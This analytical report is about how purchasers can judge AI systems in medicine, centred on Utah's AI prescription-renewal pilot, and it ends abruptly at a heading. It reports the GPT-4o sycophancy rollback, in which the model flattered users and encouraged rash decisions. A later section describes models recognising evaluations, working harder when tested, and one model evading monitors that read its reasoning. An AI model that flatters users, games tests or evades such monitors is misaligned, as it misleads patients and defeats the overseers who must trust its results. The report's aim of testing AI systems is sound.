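Chang, Hays and colleagues (2006), in *Patients' Global Ratings of Their Health Care Are Not Associated with the Technical Quality of Their Care*, compared 236 vulnerable older Americans' ratings of their care with its technical quality over 13 months. They scored technical quality against 207 indicators of what a doctor should do for a given condition. Patients who thought their doctors communicated well gave higher overall ratings, but these ratings were not significantly associated with technical quality. By a rough calculation, a study of this size would usually detect a correlation of 0.2 but miss one of 0.1, so a weak link is still possible.

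*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) compared patients' satisfaction with what happened to them afterwards, using a national US survey of 51,946 adults and tracking deaths among 36,428 of them. The most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital stay, 9% higher health spending and a 26% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%) than the least satisfied quarter. One possible reason is that doctors who want to please their patients order tests and drugs that don't help.

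The result on deaths could reflect case mix, since sick people see more of their doctors and may be more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and chronic illness, but the emergency department study showed that an adjusted comparison can still give a result in the wrong direction. Manary, Boulding and colleagues argued in *The Patient Experience and Health Outcomes* (2013) that ratings are more informative when patients describe a particular visit soon after it, whereas Fenton's survey had asked about a whole year of care. Some of the same researchers had found that US hospitals with more satisfied patients had fewer readmissions within 30 days. The result on deaths is too fragile to show that pleasing patients harms them, but it counts against treating high ratings as evidence of good care.

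Ratings also depend on whether patients get what they came for. Martinez, Rood and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Antibiotic Prescribing for Respiratory Tract Infections and Patient Satisfaction in Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, studied 8,437 online consultations. About 91% of patients who received an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with about 73% of those who received no prescription. Most respiratory infections are viral, so antibiotics don't treat them. A service that renews prescriptions should expect the same bias, since the patients it turns down are the most likely to complain.

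Even if patients always found out about errors and lowered their ratings in response, the average rating would hardly change. If each of the AI's 50 extra misses in the example of 100,000 cases changed a rating from nine out of ten to zero, the average would fall by 0.0045 points. Ratings are still useful for measuring what patients can observe, such as waiting times, courtesy and whether anyone explained the result. Patients in the nurse trials often preferred nurses, who also gave them more time.

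### An AI model that users preferred

Ratings become even less reliable when a supplier trains its product on them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* how an update had made its model sycophantic. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results.

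Users could see the flattery themselves and post examples, so the mistake was discovered quickly. But a patient who receives a prescription that the software should have stopped doesn't see the mistake.

### The 99% figure behind Utah's pilot

Doctronic's programme in Utah is the best-documented case of a purchaser relying on agreement. (The state is not paying for the service, but it decides whether the company may offer it.) At the launch, Deseret News (2026) reported the company's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure came from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video, which Doctronic had cited in its application to the state. The AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis in 81%. Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody independent had reviewed it, according to Perrone (2026),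 in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

The diagnoses differed in 97 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four. So in at least 93 cases, the AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis but still counted as agreeing on treatment. This may be harmless, because many minor infections call for the same advice, but it may also mean that the treatment plans were compared loosely.

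The clinicians' decisions were not independent either. According to Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians in Real-World Test*, the clinicians had access to the AI's notes. A doctor who reads a sensible plan before seeing the patient will often adopt it, so some of the 99.2% agreement is probably due to clinicians following the AI's plan.

The study also tested a different task, because urgent-care patients arrive with a new complaint, while the main question in a renewal is whether anything has changed since the last prescription. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

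### What each phase of the pilot requires

Published accounts differ on how long doctors will check the AI's decisions. The contract resolves most of these differences. Both sides signed it in October 2025, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy titles it *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors | Measures added in this phase |
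|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with doctors, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

Each quarter in the third phase, Doctronic must also analyse the cases referred to doctors, and each year it must review the system's performance and clinical outcomes.

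Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the contract requires doctors to check all of them. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes decisions without direct human oversight after 250 cases. The AI will then send prescriptions without prior approval, but doctors must still review the next 1,000 patients' cases afterwards. Stanford professor Michelle Mello's account in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches the contract.

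Nonalgorithmic describes the 250 and the 1,000 as applying to each group of medicines, which is stricter than the signed text. This may reflect a later change, since the head of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing. The state has also said that the AI must show consistent safety before phase two begins, so 250 patients may be a minimum. In July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every order.

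The table's last column includes no count of patients who came to harm. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but it may never hear of one that another hospital treats.

### The results after five months

Utah published the first results in May 2026. The table applies the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reported to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
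| AI recommends renewal (72%) | 720 |
| First doctor agrees (91% of 720) | 655 |
| First doctor asks for more information | 65 |
| Neither doctor approves (3% of 720) | 22 |
| AI refers the request to a doctor (28%) | 280 |
| Doctor agrees that the referral was needed (69% of 280) | 193 |
| Doctor considers the referral overcautious (31% of 280) | 87 |

The headline figures of 91% and 97% cover only the requests the AI would have approved. If the needless referrals also count as disagreements, the AI and the first doctor agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85%.

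Some of that agreement would have occurred whatever the AI did, because most renewals are routine. If the doctors would have renewed the 87 requests they called overcautious referrals, they favoured renewal in 742 cases. A program that approved everything would therefore have agreed with them 74% of the time. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

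*κ* = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Two decision-makers who approve 72% and 74.2% of requests at random would agree on 60.6% of them. With actual agreement of 84.8%, kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Researchers usually regard 0.61 as respectable, but it sounds much less impressive than 97%.

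The 97% also comes from a procedure that could raise agreement but not lower it. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and approved about two-thirds of them. No second doctor reviewed the 655 that the first had accepted, some of which a colleague might have questioned. If two doctors each independently questioned 9% of the AI's renewals, 99% of the renewals would have at least one doctor's approval, but only 83% would have both. The rule for combining the doctors' opinions can therefore change the agreement rate by 16 percentage points, even if the AI's decisions stay the same.

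The best argument for the AI is that doctors also disagree with one another, so it would be unreasonable to demand much more than an equal rate of agreement. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, states that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. But equal rates of agreement can hide different kinds of error. Two doctors may differ mainly over borderline requests, such as whether a patient with stable blood pressure needs another test, while a program may differ from both over a patient who is plainly unwell.

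At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had graded the severity of the disagreements using a published framework, and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk". This is better evidence than a percentage alone, but the company did the grading itself and graded only cases in which a reviewer had objected.

### What neither the AI nor the doctor could see

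Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals using information that the AI had gathered. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they questioned 9% of renewals and wanted more information for those, such as laboratory results.

The AI uses patients' answers to questions about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, along with a national database of prescriptions. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) listed information that such a database does not reliably contain, including blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses that a patient may not mention, and notes from a recent hospital stay. If a patient's kidneys have begun to fail and the patient doesn't know, neither the AI nor the doctor who reads its summary will have a reason to stop the medicine, and the pilot will count their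 agreement as a success.

Alan Smith, the family doctor who heads the licensing board, gave Perrone a similar example. The AI may renew blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith said patients' circumstances have often changed when they come back after six months.

The office replied that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Doctors covering for a colleague approve queues of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days based on the pharmacy's own records. This comparison is fair for judging whether patients are worse off than before. But the office acknowledged that it is not a complete defence, because test results over time matter most in long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their health records or have a free video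 consultation.

The memo is inconsistent about laboratory monitoring. It recommends a soft rule partly because the list of medicines excludes drugs that need routine monitoring, but it also proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing certain blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. For at least those drugs, an agreement rate based on the AI's summary left out information that the state's own experts considered necessary.

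The contract also calls for a language model to review every conversation. Since different models often make the same mistakes, its approval gives less assurance than a second opinion normally would.

### How 97% agreement can hide most serious cases

An agreement rate gives every disagreement equal weight. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for a renewal, and 30 of them have a problem so serious that a careful, fully informed doctor would stop it. Three systems handle the same requests.

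| | System A | System B | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious cases stopped | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Serious cases renewed (misses) | 20 | 3 | 30 |
| Safe requests referred needlessly | 10 | 27 | 0 |
| Agreement with the doctor | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Share of serious cases missed | 67% | 10% | 100% |

Each system disagrees with the doctor 30 times, so all three score 97%, even though System A misses two-thirds of the people the check is meant to protect and the last system doesn't check anything.

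The purchaser needs the bottom row, and filling it in requires enough serious cases. If three in every 100 requests involved a serious problem, the 1,250 patients in Utah's first two phases would include about 38 such cases. If the rate were one in 1,000, they would include one or two, and a purchaser would need a far larger audit. The example also assumes that the doctor is always right. If ten more people had a problem visible only in blood tests that nobody looked at, a reviewer working from the AI's summary would approve all ten, and each approval would count as agreement.

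A purchaser can make care worse by trying to raise the agreement rate. The most visible fault in Utah's results is that 31% of referrals were overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Suppose a looser threshold cleared all 87 needless referrals per 1,000 requests but also approved requests from 19 of the 193 patients who did need a doctor. Overall agreement would rise from 85% to 92%. The state seems aware of the danger. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, it called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and added that it would not rush to reduce it.

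### The state's reply and the independent evaluation

In an April 2026 letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the board had learned of the contract only after it was made. They called for the state to suspend the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill, so the programme was already operating at the standard of care. This is a reasonable reply to a demand for immediate suspension, because the AI was not yet prescribing alone, but it does little to show whether the AI should do so later. On that question, the department invited the board to examine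 how often doctors agreed with the AI and how often cases went to a doctor, which are the measures least able to reveal a mistake that the AI and the doctors share.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation after deployment. Utah has since begun one, and its slides list third-party validation of the data that Doctronic reports. A separate outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities, but the AI office considered harm to typical users unlikely because of the programme's other safeguards.

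In October, Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, still quoted the 91% and 97% from May and mentioned no independent findings. Yesil argued that agreement measures whether the AI follows the protocol, not whether patients avoid harm. The value of the independent evaluation will depend on what the evaluators can see. New reviewers reading the same summaries would remove any bias that came from working for Doctronic, but without full medical records they would not know that a patient's kidney function was declining. They would also need to follow patients for months to learn who was harmed.

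The outcome matters for more than prescriptions for blood pressure tablets, because the state used its slides to ask the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

### Judging the AI's work beside a human's

Utah's reviewers saw a recommendation and decided whether to object. In a more demanding method, experts compare a person's work with an AI's on the same task and judge which is better. If they don't know which is which, neither loyalty to colleagues nor trust in the software can affect their verdict. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) used such blind comparisons for work from 44 occupations.

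*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) also compares finished work. The researchers gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index, and about 21% for two other leading models.

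This scale is much more informative than one on which a program that approves everything scores 97%. It separates good systems from mediocre ones and records improvement. It also shows the remaining shortfall clearly, because the best system still did worse than the professional on nearly three projects in five. However, a purchaser should not take 41.3% as a forecast for its own work, since the projects are whole commissions and much harder than a renewal.

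Utah could adapt the method. Doctors outside the company would receive two unlabelled decisions on the same patient, one from the AI and one from a doctor who had not seen the AI's answer, together with the full health record. They would say which decision they would rather defend. The state could afford to do this only for a sample of cases.

Experts can judge only what they are shown, though. Two radiologists may both prefer the clearer of two reports even when neither mentions a tumour that will become apparent next year. Side-by-side judging works best when most faults are visible in the finished product, as in an animation or a set of building plans, and less well when the fault is something nobody noticed.

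### Counting later corrections

Software firms keep a history of every change to their code, so a manager can also measure quality without asking for opinions, by counting how many changes a colleague later had to undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

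The share of changes that are later reversed is better evidence than satisfaction or agreement, because undoing a change takes effort and people do it only when something has gone wrong. It is also recorded automatically and covers every case. But if a firm makes twice as many changes, a steady share means twice as many reversals, such as six in 200 instead of three in 100, and each may have caused trouble before somebody caught it. The share also leaves out security flaws that nobody has found and faulty changes that developers may repair with a new change. If reviewers are overwhelmed, they may find fewer faults, which would lower the share even though checking had got worse.

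A rough equivalent in medicine is another prescriber stopping a renewed medicine or changing its dose within 90 days, which the prescription database that Doctronic already consults would often show. The state could compare how often this happens after the AI's renewals and after doctors' renewals of the same drugs. Many changes would be routine, so only the difference between the two rates would be informative, and it would need adjusting for case mix. The AI office admits it does not know how people who choose the service differ from other patients. Patients who use the service because they have no regular doctor are the hardest to follow, since there may be nobody to correct their prescriptions.

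## Tests with planted cases

Later corrections reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A purchaser can find others with planted cases, which are test cases with known answers mixed in among real ones. Suppose a laboratory has confirmed that a mole was a melanoma, and a health service submits the old photograph to its AI tool as if it came from a new patient. If the tool judges the mole harmless, the health service learns of the mistake the same day, without harm to any patient.

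A tester can also send the same planted case to a nurse, a doctor and a program, so differences between their answers cannot come from differences between patients. The tester therefore does not need a natural experiment, such as the duty rosters Chan and Chen used.

Planted cases also make rare conditions easier to study. A randomised trial has to recruit tens of thousands of healthy people to include enough who are ill, but every planted case can have the condition. If the AI missed 45 of 300 such cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 11% to 20%, enough to show that it does worse than an expert who misses 10%.

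### Actors, written cases and medical records

Medical researchers have long used "standardised patients", healthy people who learn a patient's story, visit clinics unannounced and report what the clinician did. Peabody and colleagues compared this method with two cheaper ones in *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000). In 1997 they randomly picked 20 of the 98 doctors who had agreed to take part at two VA clinics. Actors presented each doctor with eight cases covering four common conditions. The researchers also examined the doctors' notes from the same visits and gave them written versions of the cases to answer.

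The score was the percentage of necessary steps that the doctor took, with necessity judged by national guidelines and local experts. The doctors scored 76.2% by the actors' reports, 71.0% on the written cases and 65.6% by their medical records. In a later study at four sites, the figures were 73%, 68% and 63% (UCSF, 2004).

The actors' reports are the best of the three measures because the actors were in the room. The records understated the doctors' work by about ten points in both studies, presumably because doctors do things they don't write down. If a purchaser compared an expert with an AI system by auditing their notes, the comparison would therefore be biased towards the AI, which can log every question it asks.

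The written cases came within about five points of the actors' reports and are much cheaper, so a purchaser might reasonably conclude that a written examination is enough.

### What clinicians know and what they do

Das, Kwan and colleagues (2015) sent 17 actors to pose as patients with 100 private providers in Delhi for their study *Use of standardised patients to assess quality of tuberculosis care*. Only 29 of the providers were qualified doctors, and the rest practised alternative medicine or had little or no training. The actors presented four kinds of tuberculosis case over 250 visits, and the providers managed the case correctly in 21% of the visits.

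The researchers later described one of the cases to 69 of the providers in an interview and asked what they would do. Pai (2015), a member of the team, reports that 73% said they would order a chest X-ray or a sputum test, the right response. When an actor had come to the same providers with the same symptoms, 10% had ordered one of these tests, so most of them knew what to do but had not done it.

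Researchers call this the know-do gap. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 47 percentage points in a Chinese study of tuberculosis. In *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015) studied 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, four-fifths of whom had no medical degree. An actor visited some of them, playing the father of a two-year-old who was at home with diarrhoea. In interviews, 20.9% of the practitioners prescribed something potentially harmful for such a child. With the actor, 71.9% did so, in consultations that averaged 1.6 minutes.

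Working conditions might explain these gaps, but lack of knowledge cannot. Das, Holla and colleagues (2016) found in *Quality and Accountability in Health Care Delivery* that Indian doctors who worked in both public and private clinics gave better care in their private ones. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019) report in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* that when researchers in Mumbai randomly assigned actors to morning or evening visits, providers managed the evening cases less well.

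No fixed correction would turn an interview score into a measure of practice, because written cases understated quality by five points in the American clinics, while interviews overstated it by 62 points in Delhi.

An AI service can also perform worse in routine use than in a demonstration. A supplier may demonstrate its best model and then run a cheaper one, limit the computing time for each case or give it less of the patient's record. Like the Delhi interviews, the demonstration shows what is possible under good conditions. A purchaser needs to test the service that its patients use, through the same website or image archive.

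### One patient and 180 dentists

Planted cases can also measure overtreatment. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one test patient to 180 randomly chosen Swiss dentists for a check-up, with the same X-ray each time. He had slight decay, limited to the enamel. Under Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four dentists the researchers consulted agreed.

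Fifty of the dentists, or 28%, recommended unnecessary fillings. Each proposed between one and six, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. The average estimate was 535 Swiss francs. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend unnecessary work, which suggests that some did so because they had too few patients booked.

An ordinary patient would have had little chance of noticing a bad recommendation, since dental advice is a credence good. The researchers could count the bad recommendations only because they knew the correct one. But they used only one patient, and the rate might have been much higher or lower with another.

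They also could not test for undertreatment, because they considered it unethical to leave a patient with a tooth that needed work for the length of the study. AI largely removes this obstacle when the case is an image. A patient whose cancer appears in a stored scan has already been treated, so a purchaser can submit the scan as often as it likes. Planted cases can therefore measure misses as well as overtreatment.

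One patient was informative because 180 dentists each made their own judgement. But a hospital that sent one image to the same AI program 180 times would get much the same answer every time, so it needs several hundred different cases to test the program.

### Laboratories that know they are being tested

A planted case is useful only if the service handles it like a real one. In an experiment described in *Crisis in Drug Testing* (Hansen, Caudill and Boone, 1985), the US Centers for Disease Control sent prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories through methadone clinics, as if they came from patients. Depending on the laboratory, between 19% and 100% of the samples that contained amphetamines came back negative. One laboratory reported methadone in 66% of the samples that contained none. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

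*A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes some ways laboratories take this extra care. A laboratory may analyse a test sample several times and report the average, although it analyses routine samples only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments before a test.

Most tests of forensic laboratories are open, meaning that the analysts know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that such tests also differ from casework in packaging and paperwork, and that scholars have criticised them for being too easy. A purchaser learns little from an easy test, even if the analysts don't recognise it as a test. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* argues that a test must contain cases of varying difficulty to separate the best performers from the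 worst.

The Houston Forensic Science Center runs hidden tests as well as the open ones that its accreditation requires. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the centre studied the way evidence normally reached each section, from toxicology to fingerprints, and then created false cases that arrived in the same way. These cases test the whole process, including evidence handling, while an open test mainly covers the analysis.

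### Building a test for an AI service

The best planted cases are usually real ones whose outcome is now certain. A hospital's archive holds many, but because of the selective labels problem, most are cases that somebody caught at the time, which can badly distort the comparison. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI missed 23 of the 250 cancers that radiologists found, but it found 19 others. A test that used only those 250 cancers would have given the radiologists a perfect score and the AI 91%, although the two found almost the same number in total. A fairer set would include interval cancers, together with the earlier mammograms that readers had cleared.

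The purchaser must decide the right answer to each case before the test begins. Laboratory results and long follow-up are the most reliable basis for these answers. Where neither exists, several experts can judge each case separately, with the full medical record and without seeing the AI's answer. Some cases have more than one acceptable answer. If a patient's blood test is overdue, for example, a prescribing service might reasonably ask for a new test or refer the patient to a doctor.

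It also helps to count different errors separately. Kwan and colleagues found that many providers who ordered the right tuberculosis test also prescribed unnecessary antibiotics. The share of cases scored "correct" fell sharply when the researchers counted the antibiotics as a mistake. They recommend publishing each part of the score, because a single score doesn't show which errors were counted.

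The planted cases must reflect the mix of patients that the service sees. Difficult cases reveal the most, but including too many makes the service look worse than it is. Suppose 200 of the 300 planted cancers are easy to see and 100 are hard. If the AI misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, it misses 45 in all.

| Share of the service's cancers that are hard to see | Miss rate among its patients |
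|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 33%, as in the test | 15% |
| 60% | 23% |

The purchaser can correct for this by weighting the two rates, but only if it knows roughly how common hard cancers are among its own patients. That may be difficult to find out. In India, Kwan and colleagues had to estimate each provider's caseload by counting the people in the waiting room. A planted set also contains only the kinds of case its makers thought of, so a purchaser still needs to re-read a random sample of real cases.

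The purchaser should hide the test by submitting planted cases through the normal route, at irregular times, with plausible names and dates. The supplier can agree in the contract to receive planted cases without learning when they will arrive. This consent need not spoil the test. The Delhi providers had all agreed to take part in the research, yet they detected the actor in only 11 of the 232 visits that a follow-up survey covered.

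In a clinic that sees only about 20 people with the condition each year, 300 planted cases would be obvious. But if 50 clinics run the same version of the software with the same settings, each can submit six. Prescribing is harder to test in secret. A false patient in Utah would need a history in the national prescription database, and somebody would have to make sure no pharmacy dispensed the medicine. A state could probably arrange this, but a small clinic could not.

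Planted cases become less useful once a supplier has the answers, because it can train its system on them, perhaps without meaning to if its logs feed into the next version. The purchaser should replace part of the set in every round and compare the scores on old and new cases of similar difficulty. If only the scores on old cases improve, the answers have probably leaked. In one Indian study of a training course for informal providers, the researchers did not tell the trainers which conditions they would test, so the trainers could not teach to the test. A purchaser can withhold the details from its supplier for the same reason. The supplier then cannot fix faults it does not know about, but the purchaser can hand over each case when retiring it.

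Making the test costs more than running it, because experts must spend time preparing cases and agreeing on answers. At Doctronic's price of $4 per renewal, 300 planted requests would cost $1,200. Kwan and colleagues found much the same with actors, who cost a great deal to recruit and train but little per visit. Once the set of cases exists, a purchaser can use it every month and detect a decline soon after the supplier changes its model.

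Planted cases can also test the doctors who sign off on the AI's decisions. A tester can put 30 wrong recommendations into a doctor's queue and count the objections, as long as someone keeps any approved ones from reaching a patient. The doctor's review is a real safeguard if it catches 27 of them, but not if it catches five. Staff may resent the tests, so managers should announce them in advance and use the results to decide how much work to give each reviewer.

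### When simulated patients are easier than real ones

Images are easy to plant because a copy of a scan is as good as the original. Services that talk to patients are harder to test because actors must play the patients. Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that actors learn to describe their symptoms without misleading the clinician, while many real patients give a confused account. An actor also cannot imitate a broken leg or a pregnancy, and researchers have not yet validated the method for repeated visits to the same clinician, which is how most long-term illness is managed.

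Software that plays the patient costs less than an actor but may measure something else. In seven Chinese provinces, researchers sent actors posing as patients to primary care clinics and later gave the same doctors similar cases on a computer. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* reports how closely the two scores matched, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no agreement. Agreement was 0.37 for the questions doctors asked, 0.27 for physical examinations, and −0.03 for tests ordered. These figures are rough because only 146 of the 720 visits had a matching computer score, but they are too low for a purchaser to have used one method in place of the other.

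In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues showed how far results can fall when real people replace the ideal patient. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 members of the public had to work out what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked, such as a search engine.

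When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people who used other sources. Some model users left out important symptoms, and others did not act on the model's correct suggestions. Simulated conversations in which language models played the patients did not predict how badly the real ones would go.

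These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details. But a high score on complete, well-written cases isn't evidence that they are, because the 2024 models also scored well on those cases.

Instead of scripting planted cases, a purchaser can recruit volunteers who resemble its patients in age, education and first language, give them a situation to imagine, and let them describe it in their own words. It should then score what each volunteer decides to do, because a correct answer does not help a user who misunderstands it. This costs more than a script, since each volunteer can try only a few cases.

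A good result from volunteers probably still overstates somewhat how well the AI would do with real patients. Volunteers have read a description that includes the important symptoms, whereas a sick person may not know which symptoms matter or may be too embarrassed to mention them. Unlike many patients, volunteers are also not frightened or in pain.

### When a model recognises the test

Language models can sometimes recognise a test from its wording, much as laboratory staff could recognise test samples by their packaging. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a document in which OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its model GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If such a model works more carefully when it detects a test, its score will overstate the quality of its everyday work. Simple image classifiers are much less exposed to this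 problem because they score each image without reasoning about where it came from. But their suppliers could still recognise a test and send it to a better version.

The main defence against a model recognising planted cases is to disguise them well. Real requests from the purchaser's own records, with the names changed and the spelling mistakes kept, are harder to recognise than tidy, invented cases. The purchaser can check the disguise by mixing planted and real cases and asking clinicians, or another AI model, to pick out the planted ones. If they do no better than chance, the disguise is probably adequate, although the model under test might notice something they missed.

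A purchaser can also measure whether the AI performs differently on cases it recognises as tests. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent samples to 50 commercial laboratories both openly, as tests, and in disguise. A purchaser could likewise label half of the planted cases as tests and leave the other half unlabelled. If the AI misses 5% of the labelled cases and 12% of the unlabelled ones, its behaviour probably depends on whether it recognises a test. About 245 cases of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

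The comparison fails if the model also recognises the hidden cases, because both scores will then be equally good but misleading. Reading the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested can help, but the same OpenAI document reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A gap between open and hidden scores is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but equal scores are only weak evidence that there is none.

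## Checking an AI system in use when most errors leave no trace

Planted cases test an AI system only on problems that somebody thought to include. To learn how it performs on real patients, a purchaser has to check its everyday decisions, and its misses are much harder to find than its false alarms.

### What the records leave out

In the example of 100,000 cases, the AI misses 150 of the 1,000 people with the condition. Suppose it flags 5,000 people and clears the other 95,000, and doctors examine everyone it flags but hardly anyone it clears.

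| | Has the condition | Does not have it | What the records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then examined | 850 | 4,150 | Both numbers |
| Cleared, not examined | 150 | 94,850 | Only the total of 95,000 |

The purchaser can see that the system found 850 cases, but doesn't know that 1,000 people were ill or that an expert would have found 900. If only 944 had been ill, an expert who missed 10% of them would also have found 850.

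The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017). Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant.

Past records may show the outcomes of only some decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, found this problem when advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. When the company's loan officers had approved an application that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. No such record existed for applications that they had refused and the AI would have approved. Similarly, old medical records can show which of the patients that doctors tested the AI would have missed, but not which of the patients they sent home it would have caught.

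Differences between human decision-makers can make up for some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues use these differences in a method they call contraction. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge 70. An algorithm picks 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 70 whose behaviour is already known because the judge released them. If seven of these failed to return, compared with ten of the strict judge's 70, the algorithm chose better than the strict judge, provided the two judges receive similar defendants. A hospital could do the same with the doctor who orders the most biopsies, but only while its doctors still make the decisions. Once one program decides every case, there are no differences in leniency to compare.

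### Why years of working with a machine may not help

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gürkan, 2023) shows mathematically that a doctor who supervises an AI system can fail to learn how good it is. In the paper's model, a decision-maker oversees a machine on a long series of high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether to perform a biopsy. The decision-maker mainly tries to make the best choice for each patient, and finds out whether the machine was right only after deciding to act.

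A dermatologist might use software that misses many melanomas but is usually right when it recommends a biopsy. When the dermatologist follows such a recommendation, the laboratory usually confirms it, and the dermatologist trusts the software more. When the software clears a mole and the dermatologist agrees, no biopsy is done and no result comes back. As trust grows, the dermatologist overrules fewer of these clearances and so has fewer chances to discover a miss.

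De Véricourt and Gürkan identify two ways learning can go wrong. The decision-maker may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't, or may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever ignoring it completely. *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an account from the researchers' business school, ESMT Berlin, notes that people often blame such overruling on mistrust of machines. In the researchers' model, a lack of feedback alone can cause it.

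This result is theoretical and does not show how often real doctors get stuck. It also depends on the decision-maker never checking a case purely to learn something. A doctor can't order a biopsy of a harmless-looking mole just to test the software, but the health service can pay someone else to recheck the photograph.

### Randomising who sees the AI's advice

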